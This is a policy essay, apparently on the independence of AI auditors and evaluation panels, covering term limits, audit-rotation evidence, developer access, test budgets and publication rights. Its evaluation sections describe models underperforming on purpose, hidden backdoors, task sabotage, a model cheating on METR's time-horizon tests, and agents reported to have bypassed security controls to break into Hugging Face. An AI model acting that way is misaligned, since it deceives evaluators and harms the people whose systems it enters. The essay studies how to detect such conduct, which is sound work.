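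The office's staff have looser rules. Their first terms last up to three years, and the director can extend them by up to three years at a time. Those who came from the Fund's own staff can return to their old department, or an equivalent post, if they have spent six years or less in the office. An economist might therefore evaluate a lending programme and then go back to work beside the people who ran it. The right to return protects her from losing her career over a critical report, but she may still want to stay on good terms with her future colleagues. Most of the full-time staff must come from outside the Fund, which limits the problem, but they can apply for jobs at the Fund after three years in the office, so they may have similar worries.

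The head of the IMF's internal investigations office serves a three-year term, which can be renewed once for six years. This lets the Fund replace someone who does the job badly after three years, but it also gives the head a strong incentive during that first term to please whoever decides on the renewal.

The US Comptroller General has the longest term of these officials. She or he runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, the President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, for 15 years and without any possibility of reappointment. A commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates. The President cannot dismiss the Comptroller General. Congress can do so by impeachment, or by a joint resolution after notice and a chance for a hearing. A joint resolution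 needs one of these grounds:

- permanent disability
- inefficiency
- neglect of duty
- malfeasance
- a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude

The removal procedure probably protects the Comptroller General more than the list of grounds for removal does. "Inefficiency" is vague enough to cover almost anything, but both houses of Congress would have to act in public.

Strong protection from removal also makes the choice of appointee more important. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to head the GAO. According to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, the nomination was controversial because the GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding money that Congress had approved. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, complained that Republicans had skipped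 the commission's bipartisan deliberations. By December 1, a Senate committee had advanced the nomination, but Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, was keeping it out of a group vote with other nominees (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*).

If the Senate confirms him in December, Ueland could serve until late 2041. The rules that would stop a future president from firing a fair-minded auditor would also protect a partisan one. Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026) reports that more than a dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Congress in September to take the appointment away from the president. The same risk is a good reason not to let one person appoint every member of an AI panel.

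### The EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel that advises the EU's AI Office, by contrast, has renewable terms. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its experts' terms at two years "with the possibility of renewals" and doesn't limit how many. The chair and vice-chair can serve at most two terms in those roles. The European Commission listed 60 experts, the maximum, in November 2026.

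| Post | Term | Second term? | Who can remove the holder | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank Inspection Panel member | 5 years | No | Executive Directors, for cause | None at the World Bank Group |
| IMF evaluation director | 6 years, plus 1 in exceptional cases | No | Executive Board, at any time | None on the Fund's regular staff |
| US Comptroller General | 15 years | No | Congress, by impeachment or on listed grounds | No explicit rule |
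| EU scientific panel expert | 2 years | Yes, with no stated limit | Commission, mainly for breaking rules on independence or confidentiality | No explicit rule |

The Commission can dismiss an expert who no longer meets the rules on independence or confidentiality. This resembles removal for cause, but it doesn't protect experts much, because the Commission can decline to renew any of them within two years. All the terms also appear to end together, since replacements serve only the rest of the current term. The Commission could therefore change the whole panel at once.

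The Commission controls rewards besides reappointment. It decides, after consulting the chair, which experts work on which tasks, and experts earn fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A single non-renewable term would not change either arrangement.

There are good reasons not to worry too much about the current panel. Most of its experts work in universities, so few depend on the Commission for a living. They can prepare alerts about dangerous models on their own initiative, and an alert needs a majority of the members, which makes it hard to block by pressuring a few of them. Short terms also let the Commission replace experts whose knowledge is out of date. The weakness would matter more if the Commission started to rely on panel members to evaluate particular models, because a few people would then be responsible for findings worth a lot of money to a developer.

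Short renewable terms seem to be the usual choice for AI panels. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends renewable two-year terms for the panel's experts. The proposal would exclude anyone with current direct ties to industry or government, but a council of 40 member states would still have to approve an expert's second term. The panel would summarise research, so no single company would have much to lose from its reports.

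### What rotation has done for financial audit

Financial auditors have been subject to rotation rules for decades. In the US, the partner leading a listed company's audit had to step aside after at most seven years, until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rule. Lead partners and the partners who review their work must now leave the audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five, but their firm can keep the client indefinitely.

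Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied the five-year limit on lead audit partners using confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises US auditors. They followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. Lead partners changed 3,852 times in that period, and 62% of the changes happened because the partner had reached the limit. They looked for signs that audits got worse as partners stayed longer, such as unusual accruals, restated accounts and problems that inspectors found.

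On average, they found no decline. The study was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets, so it probably didn't miss a big effect. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to their accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived, perhaps because some newcomers spotted old mistakes.

The five-year rule may still be useful despite these results. Every partner in the study was subject to it, so the study couldn't measure the effect of spending 15 years with one client. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline in audit quality. Earlier studies, many of them smaller or from other countries, disagreed on whether partner rotation made audits better, worse or no different.

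The EU also limits how long a firm can audit the same company. Since a reform that took effect in 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers must change audit firms after ten years, and the old firm can't return for four. Member states may extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if two or more firms audit it jointly. Individual partners must rotate after seven years at most. The Digital Services Act has a similar limit for audits of online platforms. An auditor may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row. The first ones covered a period starting in August 2023, so no auditor can reach the limit before 2033.

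Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, tested whether new auditors look at different things. European auditors must list the matters that most needed their attention, such as the value of a particular factory or a disputed tax bill. Federsel compared these lists across 6,103 yearly reports from companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022. The topics changed considerably when the audit firm changed but stayed mostly the same when only the partner did, perhaps because the new partner inherited the old team and the firm's standard methods.

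A new auditor could drop an important topic as easily as add one, so a different list isn't necessarily better. Studies of single countries also conflict. Federsel cites one of Italy in which only partner rotation improved audits, and one of South Africa in which only a change of firm altered the topics. Austria, the Czech Republic and Spain tried compulsory firm rotation before the EU reform and gave it up.

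The US considered the same idea and rejected it. The PCAOB asked for comments on compulsory firm rotation in 2011, the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid it in 2013, and the board then dropped the project. FM magazine's *Europe takes step toward mandatory audit firm rotation* quotes Barry Melancon, then head of the main US accountants' association, as saying that most stakeholders opposed rotation because of its cost and the "lack of evidence it will enhance audit quality". His members stood to lose long-standing clients, but he was right that there was little such evidence.

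The drawbacks of changing auditors are clearer. Gipper and colleagues also studied 431 cases in which a company changed its audit firm. In the first year, the new firm charged much less and worked many more hours than the old one. Inspectors were also more likely to find problems with its work, probably because it was still learning about the client.

### Why a panel is not an audit firm

These studies are only a partial guide to AI panels, because mandatory rotation leaves the client with most of its power over the audit firm. Suppose an audit earns a firm $500,000 in profit a year and the law requires the client to change firms after ten years. If the client replaces the firm after the first audit, the firm loses nine years of profit, or $4.5 million. The potential loss falls to $500,000 after the ninth audit and reaches zero only in the tenth year. A panel member limited to a single term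 never has a reappointment to lose.

Rotating auditors can do little when the company still chooses and pays them. In Gujarat, pollution auditors could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet many of their reports were false. A factory that had to change auditors could look for another lenient one.

The EU also hoped that firm rotation would help smaller audit firms win clients from the dominant ones, as *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, finds that the market remains concentrated and that the number of auditors and firms has fallen. A panel doesn't compete for clients, so this outcome isn't a reason to reject fixed terms for its members.

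Studies of audit firm rotation are more useful for judging the harm done by inexperience. Changing firms probably does more harm than replacing one panel member in seven, because a new firm arrives with no knowledge of the client, while a new member joins colleagues who have examined the same developers before. The studies of courts are better evidence on reappointment, because the judges who lost the chance of another term were individuals with their own careers, as panel members would be.

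Some of this protection could also extend to commercial auditors. Illinois, for example, requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year, which lets the developer replace a strict auditor after 12 months. A law could instead let the developer choose an auditor for a single four-year term, allow dismissal only for causes such as fraud or incompetence, and then bar the firm from auditing that developer for the next four years.

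### Lost expertise, early mistakes and the last year in office

The most common objection to term limits is that they lose knowledge. FM magazine quotes a warning that a new auditor could take years to understand a company as well as the old one did. The problem could be worse in AI, where few people can judge a frontier model. A seven-member panel with non-renewable two-year terms would need 35 people in a decade, and Europe or the US might not have that many qualified people without ties to developers.

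Longer terms solve much of this. With seven-year terms, the same panel would need only ten new members in a decade. Former members could also train their successors or advise on technical questions without voting. The drawback of long terms is that members' knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone appointed in December 2019 for seven years would have joined before GPT-3 existed and would now be judging models that can break into company networks unaided. She would have learned a lot on the job, but a panel of only long-serving members might miss new kinds of risk.

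New members also make mistakes. Gipper and colleagues found signs that, at US audit firms, incoming partners for large, complex clients "shadow" the outgoing partner, so most of the learning happens before the handover. A panel could do something similar by appointing each new member three months early, with access to files but no vote. Staggering terms so that they end in different years also helps, because experienced members can check a newcomer's work.

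A member in the last year of a non-renewable term will soon need another job, and a developer may be the obvious place to look. A ban on renewal can therefore make her depend less on the appointer and more on a future employer. The World Bank and the IMF deal with this by closing their own staff jobs to former panel members and evaluation directors. That works because those people have many other places to work. An AI specialist might refuse to join a panel that barred her from working for any developer for life.

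A paid 12-month ban covering only the developers she audited is more realistic. A year's salary is small compared with what a developer could gain from a favourable report. The ban wouldn't remove the temptation altogether, since a developer could wait a year before making an offer.

Rotation can also create last-year problems. EUTRUST's *When Auditor Rotation Creates a Short Horizon* summarises a 2026 study of Italy, where limits on both firms and partners can leave a partner with only a short time on an audit. If the firm must leave after nine years and its first partner serves seven, the second partner has two. A panel would have the same problem if it limited how long a member could examine one developer without considering how much of her term was left.

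Members who can't be reappointed or easily removed may do very little work. Gipper and colleagues found that when partners left an audit early for no clear reason, inspectors had more often found serious problems the year before, which suggests that firms sometimes remove partners for poor work. Panels need a way to do the same, so the grounds for removal should include "neglect of duty", with specific tests such as missing half of the panel's meetings in a year. A body other than the appointer, such as a court, should decide whether a member has neglected their duty.

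### A schedule for a seven-member panel

Term length affects how much experience the panel has and how much power a single government gets. The table assumes a seven-member panel whose members serve one term each, with end dates spread as evenly as possible and no early resignations. It counts experience just after new members join each year.

| Length of term | New members each year | Members with at least two years' experience | Seats filled during a four-year government |
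|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 or 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 years | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| 5 years | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 |
| 7 years | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 years | 0 or 1 | 5 or 6 | 2 or 3 |

Two-year terms are too short if members can't renew them, because nobody on the panel would have two years' experience when new members arrived. Five-year terms give a reasonable mix of new and experienced members, but a government that lasted four years could choose most of the panel's members. Even with seven-year terms, it could choose four out of seven, a bare majority. Ten-year terms would prevent that, but would keep people in place for a very long time in a fast-moving field.

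Seven years is probably the best length if more than one body makes the appointments. For example, a government might fill three of the seven seats, a national science academy two and the courts two. The government's appointees would always be a minority, so it would need at least one other member to agree in order to control a finding. Only one member at a time would be in her last year, so a developer hoping to influence the panel with a job offer would usually have one obvious target. The panel could make this harder by not letting that member lead an audit.

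The first seven members need terms of different lengths, or they would all leave together. If the panel opened in January 2028, they could draw lots for terms of three to nine years. One member would then leave each January from 2031, and each successor would serve seven years. A minimum of three years is better than one because nobody would have to leave just as she was becoming useful.

Members will sometimes resign early. If only eight months of a term remain, it would hardly be worth appointing a replacement for those months alone, and letting her apply for a full term afterwards would bring back the pressure that the ban on renewal is meant to prevent. The appointer could instead give her the remaining eight months and the next seven years in a single decision, so that she never has to apply for reappointment.

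## Access that the developer cannot withdraw

An evaluator that takes no money from the developer, owns none of its shares and holds a seven-year term may still need the developer's permission to test its next model. That dependence can compromise the evaluator's judgement as much as a fee can. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators had told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). This evidence is thin, because she named no one and was arguing for stricter rules, but the incentive is easy to see.

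Suppose a non-profit tests a developer's model in March and reports that the model's safeguards against cyberattacks are weak. The contract covered only that model, so the developer breaks no promise when it invites someone else to test its next model in September, and it owes nobody an explanation. The non-profit still loses the work it exists to do. In DeAngelo's inequality, Q is the benefit that the developer can take away. This includes future access, so Q is above zero even for an evaluator who charges nothing.

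A developer can also retaliate by reducing access rather than ending it, for example by giving a critic six days with the next model and a friendlier evaluator twenty. Shutting out a critic may look suspicious, which offers some protection, but only if the public knows who tested the last model.

### What each level of access can show

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. "White-box" access lets them inspect and change the internal calculations and control how the further training works. An auditor also needs access to documents and people, which matters more for judging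 the company than for judging the model.

| Access | What an auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether particular requests get past the safeguards | What the model could do without them |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether it is underperforming |
| Visible reasoning | Whether a failure looks like a refusal, a mistake or a deliberate choice | Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer |
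| Extra training on the auditor's data | Whether the model has abilities that prompting missed | Whether different training would reveal more |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has hidden abilities or behaviours that the other tests missed | Whether the company follows its own safety rules |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Whether the documents are complete |
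| Staff interviews | How people made decisions and what they left out of the documents | Whether staff feel free to speak |

Suppose an evaluator asks a public chatbot 500 questions about engineering viruses, and it refuses to answer 480. The safeguards evidently respond to direct questions, but the evaluator has learned little about what the model knows. The developer then supplies a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse. This version answers every question and gets 12% right.

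A model that scores poorly on virology questions may lack the knowledge, or it may be doing badly on purpose. The text it writes while working out an answer might reveal which, but a model can leave things out of that text. So the evaluator trains it briefly on 50 correct answers to other questions. If its score jumps to 60%, it almost certainly had the knowledge already, because 50 examples could hardly have taught it that much virology.

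Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions of a model and to its unedited reasoning as black-box access, although ordinary users normally get neither. Readers can therefore learn little about how thorough a test was from the label "black-box testing".

Prompting alone is a poor way to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger could ask a million questions without using it. Evaluators with white-box access can look for signs of the behaviour inside the model or try to induce it by altering the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that prompting had missed.

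At any level of access, it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Evaluators can show danger by getting one working recipe for a nerve agent from the model, but if a thousand attempts fail, they may simply not have tried the right method. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which does this kind of work itself, considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, though it still thinks they give companies an important incentive to improve. Even an auditor with full access to the weights should therefore report which dangers the tests could have detected and avoid calling the model safe.

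Documents help an auditor interpret test results. When METR evaluated one OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This attestation is better than none, but METR's readers still have to trust the developer. With the full internal reports, an evaluator could check whether the company had tested the model only with its safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

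Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. Minutes may record that a committee approved a release, but an auditor may have to ask its members whether they had read the test results. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if their manager isn't in the room and the company can't punish them for cooperating.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lightest access might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They would reserve the fullest access for cases such as a leap in capability or a release that depends on the results. This is sensible, but the developer shouldn't decide whether an update is minor. Evaluators are best placed to notice a leap in capability, and they can't do so until they have tested the model.

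### Time and computing budget

Developers can also limit an evaluation by restricting the evaluators' time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed, so they mainly find obvious problems.

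The computing budget matters for the same reason. If a model misbehaves with probability r on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in n runs is

**1 − (1 − r)ⁿ**

Suppose a model sabotages its task once in every 1,000 runs, each run takes two hours, and the evaluator can do 20 runs at once. The table shows what happens if the tests continue day and night.

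| Time available | Runs at once | Total runs | Chance of seeing sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 | 420 | 34% |
| 1 week | 20 | 1,680 | 81% |
| 4 weeks (20 business days) | 20 | 6,720 | 99.9% |

A developer could cut the limit from 20 simultaneous runs to five and still say truthfully that the evaluator had the model for a week, but even an accurate report that the evaluator found no sabotage would then mean very little. At $30 a run, the longest test would cost about $200,000, which a small non-profit might not have. The developer should therefore have to supply the computing power that the audit needs, without deciding how the evaluator uses it.

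Grey-box access can reduce the number of runs an evaluation needs. Evaluators who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate directly how likely it is to give a particular short answer, without asking the same question thousands of times. This helps much less with a two-hour task, where the model can go wrong in many ways.

Longer evaluations can delay releases, and the developer may change the model during testing. After four weeks, the evaluator may have studied a different version from the one the public gets. The developer could tell the evaluator what has changed and allow a few extra days to repeat the most important tests. It should also keep the tested version available after replacing it, so that a second team can check the results.

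### What the law guarantees

The strongest legal guarantee is in Article 2 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation. When the Commission orders access to a model, it specifies the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds and volumes for the developer's system, which would prevent the slowdown in the example above.

The order can cover source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the power to inspect and modify the system's state during a test. Under the regulation, it can include "all levels of access granted to employees" and more. Developers must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

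The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of its tests, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that can read an evaluator's prompts could train its next model to pass those tests. It could also see which weaknesses the evaluator was close to finding and prepare a legal response. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without this kind of privacy, it is hard to fully trust evaluators' independence or results.

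These powers belong to the Commission, so they do not help an evaluator outside the process. Article 2 also covers only the model and the systems around it, and does not mention staff interviews. But a developer that disliked the last report cannot deny the Commission's experts access to the next model.

The Illinois General Assembly's May amendment gives auditors a vaguer right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer must publish. It doesn't say who decides what is necessary, and because the developer holds the materials, its view will prevail unless someone challenges it. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but a developer could argue that it doesn't cover running the model or questioning engineers. The clause also sets no minimum time or computing budget.

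The developer may also impose security protocols, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. Reading on site is a reasonable precaution, but limits on notes can weaken the audit. An auditor who spends three days reading 600 pages of security logs without writing anything down will forget details and may struggle to defend a critical finding when the developer disputes it. The developer could instead let the auditor take notes freely and keep them on site in a locked cabinet to which only the auditor has the key.

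A more basic weakness is that auditors have a right to access only while they hold the job, so a developer can end a strict auditor's access by replacing them after a year. A single four-year term would secure both the job and the access.

### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Researchers have also worked out details of a model's design, such as its size, from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas between them.

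Most of these risks depend on how the developer provides access. Evaluators can do white-box testing without taking a copy of the model. They can send instructions through a special interface and receive the results while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's office. Charnock and colleagues list precautions already used in other industries, including personnel screening, supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts that close automatically. They also recommend limiting each evaluator's access to what the task requires. Contracts can also impose confidentiality, but the same clauses may restrict what the auditor can publish. In the EU, the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before the appointment.

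The comparison with employees also weakens the objection. If 300 engineers can already examine a model's internal activity, adding four auditors who have passed the same checks increases the risk only slightly. The objection is stronger at a small developer where only six people have such access.

Security teams like to record who connected to a server and what they did there, and Charnock and colleagues recommend such records. But a complete record would show the developer every test the evaluator runs. As a compromise, the two sides could log who connected, when, and how much data left the building, but not the prompts. If someone had to keep the full record in case of a leak, a third party could hold it under seal. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of computer hardware, might eventually let evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but for now they are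 hard to use on very large computations.

Supporting an evaluation also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and following a common standard such as AEF-1.

### Testing without permission

Some researchers test public models without asking the developer. They have little access to lose, but developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2024, the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for this work. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for doing the research, provided they acted in good faith and followed rules on reporting the flaws they found.

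A law would protect researchers better than a voluntary promise, which a company could withdraw after an embarrassing discovery. A criminal trying to extract instructions for a weapon might claim to be a researcher, so the law could protect certain conduct rather than anyone who claims the title. For instance, it could require researchers to report a serious flaw privately before publishing it, keep dangerous outputs secret and leave other users' data alone.

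Uninvited testing can make audits more honest, because an auditor who hides a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards is more likely to be caught if hundreds of outsiders are free to look for it. It can't replace an audit, though, because it usually starts after release and rarely gets beyond the public interface.

### Auditors inside the company

AB 1, a bill introduced in California on December 7, 2026, would place evaluators inside AI developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The bill would also require developers to assess catastrophic risks before using a frontier model internally and before releasing it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States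 Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

The case for permanent evaluators is that much of the risk arises between audits. In an incident that year, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to bypass security controls and break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bauer-Kahan's office says that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports, and that it is unclear whether any of them met California's existing threshold for mandatory reporting. An evaluator based at the company could hear about an incident the same day. The evaluator could also examine models that staff were using months before release, which an annual auditor might never see.

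The bill has influential supporters, including the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses it, assuming legislators will fix its technical problems, and reports that it follows recommendations from the governor's administration. Legislators could still change it a great deal, as they did with the employment rules in AB 1405.

Banking offers the closest precedent. US regulators have long stationed examiners full time at the largest banks, where they can read internal risk reports and question staff. These examiners learn far more than a visitor would, but they also spend more time with the bankers than with their own colleagues. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim found that the New York Fed's staff were often too deferential to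 the banks, even though the staff had legal powers that most AI evaluators lack.

This is a severe form of the familiarity threat, and a right of access doesn't remove it. An examiner can demand any document but has to know that it exists, and often learns of it from friendly staff. Embedded AI evaluators would face the same pressure to stay on good terms with the engineers around them. The company would also like to hire many of them. US law bars the senior examiners responsible for a bank from working there for a year after they leave the regulator, and a similar ban would suit embedded evaluators.

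A panel could get most of the benefit by separating the people who collect the evidence from those who judge it. Evaluators at the company would run tests, read documents and flag problems, and panel members working elsewhere would reach the conclusions. The evaluators could move to a different developer every two years, overlapping with their replacements for a month to show them where to look. If the law gave the panel the right of access, the developer would gain nothing by falling out with an evaluator, because her replacement would immediately have the same access.

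## The right to publish findings without the developer's consent

A developer that must give an auditor access can still protect itself by controlling what the auditor tells others. Customers, regulators and journalists see only the published report. If the developer can rewrite or block it, they learn only what the developer allows, even if the auditor saw everything and judged it fairly.

The right to publish is an audit body's power to release its findings without the developer's consent. Most audit bodies, with good reason, show the developer a draft first, so the strength of the right depends on how much the developer can do with that draft.

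### Six degrees of power over a draft

A draft report might contain this sentence: "Testers got past the safeguards against biological weapons in 31 of 100 attempts, using a method the developer had known about since March." The table ranks the powers a developer may hold, from weakest to strongest.

| Developer's power | What it allows | What happens to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing before release | The developer reads it when everyone else does |
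| Notice | The developer learns the findings in advance | It stays the same, but the developer has time to prepare an answer |
| Factual comment | The developer points out errors and the auditor decides what to change | The developer proves that it learned of the method in April, and the auditor corrects the date |
| Removal of secrets | The developer can take out certain kinds of information | The sentence stays, but a later paragraph describing the method comes out |
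| Approval of wording | The auditor needs the developer's agreement to the text | It becomes "Testers identified opportunities to strengthen the safeguards" |
| Veto | The developer can stop publication | Nobody outside reads it |

The first three leave every decision about the text with the auditor. Factual comments also improve the report, because the developer knows its own systems and will catch mistakes that would otherwise embarrass the auditor.

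Findings are no longer unedited if the developer can force the auditor to change a conclusion or how serious it sounds. A developer that can veto findings or approve their wording clearly has this power. A developer that can only remove secrets may or may not have it. Removing the recipe for an attack leaves the failure rate intact, and readers can see from the gap that something is missing. But if the developer alone decides what is secret, it could also declare the figure of 31 attempts confidential, and so veto the finding.

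A developer that controls a report's wording can mislead readers even if every number in the report is true. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them robust. A developer with power over the wording could have pressed for whichever figure suited it without introducing a false statement.

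A developer may also benefit from the power to request changes even if it never uses it. An auditor who knows that the company's lawyers will read the draft might leave out statements they would dispute. Counting the changes a developer asked for will therefore understate its influence.

### Rights, duties and who does the publishing

An auditor who has a right to publish her findings, but no duty to, can trade that right away. A developer might offer her six weeks of access to its next model if she raises a problem privately instead of publishing it, or the government that appointed her might ask her to wait until after a summit. If the law requires her to publish, she has nothing to trade, and the developer and the government know that.

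A duty to publish could force an auditor to release a badly designed test that she would rather abandon, and the public might read too much into it. The law could limit the duty to the final conclusions of a completed audit and a list of the tests behind them, and let the auditor decide whether to publish the rest.

It also matters who publishes, because developers often summarise outside evaluations in their own system cards. This saves readers time but lets the developer choose how to present the findings. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested whether someone could retrain its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported in its model card that it had adopted nine of them, but METR (2025) published a table showing eight. The most likely reason for the difference is that METR considered its request for clear criteria for classing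 a model as highly capable only partly addressed. The disagreement is small, but readers could not have noticed it if only OpenAI had published.

### What vetoes did in medicine

Drug companies have long paid university researchers to test their products, and some contracts have given the company control over publication. In the late 1980s, the maker of Synthroid, the best-selling thyroid drug in the United States, paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. Dong found all four equivalent. The company, by then Boots Pharmaceuticals, spent years attacking the study, and the contract barred anyone from publishing the results without the company's written consent.

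The medical journal JAMA accepted Dong's paper and scheduled it for January 1995. She withdrew it shortly before publication, after Boots threatened to sue and the university's lawyers told her team that it would have to defend itself. Meanwhile, scientists at Boots published their own analysis of her data, which reached the opposite conclusion. JAMA printed *Bioequivalence of Generic and Brand-name Levothyroxine Products in the Treatment of Hypothyroidism* (Dong, Hauck and colleagues, 1997) in April 1997, after press coverage led the company to give way.

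Dong and colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper versions would save American patients $356 million a year. At that rate, the 27-month delay cost patients up to $800 million, though the actual loss was certainly smaller because many would not have switched. Boots may have had some fair points about the method, since specialists kept arguing about how to test whether thyroid drugs are interchangeable, but it could have made them in a reply without stopping the paper.

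The second case involved a risk to patients. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes excess iron from the body, with funding from its manufacturer, Apotex. One of her contracts barred her from disclosing results without Apotex's consent during the trial or for a year afterward. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, and the hospital's ethics board told her to inform them. Apotex disagreed with her conclusion, ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed her conclusion. She told the patients anyway and published her findings in 1998.

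*The Olivieri Report* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2001), an inquiry commissioned by Canada's association of university teachers, found that Apotex had acted wrongly and that the hospital and university had failed to support Olivieri. Regulators in Europe and the US later approved deferiprone for some patients, so neither side clearly won the argument about the drug. Her patients still needed to know about a suspected risk while they were taking it.

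In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, published in September 2001, the editors of leading medical journals, including *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, jointly announced that they would not publish studies whose terms gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined how common such clauses were in the protocols, or written plans, of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement. Ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) gave the company a right to review or reject manuscripts, and 39 placed no constraint on publication.

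The 86% figure combines companies that could only read and comment with companies that could refuse publication. More worryingly, of the 268 published trials whose agreements Kasenda and colleagues could read, only 71 had articles that mentioned the agreement at all. Twenty-five articles suggested that the researchers had been free to publish, but in 18 of those cases the protocol documented a restriction. An auditor's statement that nobody interfered is therefore weaker evidence than the contract.

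Most of these protocols date from before the editors' rule or soon after it, so they can't show whether it worked. A smaller Danish study, *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006), found restrictions in 40 of 44 protocols from 1994 and 1995 and similar ones in protocols from 2004, which suggests that the rule changed little at first.

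*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the US drug regulator's results for 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive, and three were published as the regulator saw them. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the regulator's figure was 51%. The study couldn't establish whether companies, authors or journals were responsible for each gap. But the 11 results made to look positive show that control over wording can mislead readers as badly as the power to block publication.

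### Free to write, but only about some things

A researcher can control every word of a paper and still depend on the company for what the paper is about. Before the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected politics. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could check drafts for legal and privacy problems but could not block a finding it disliked, which on the ranking above is no more than a power to remove secrets.

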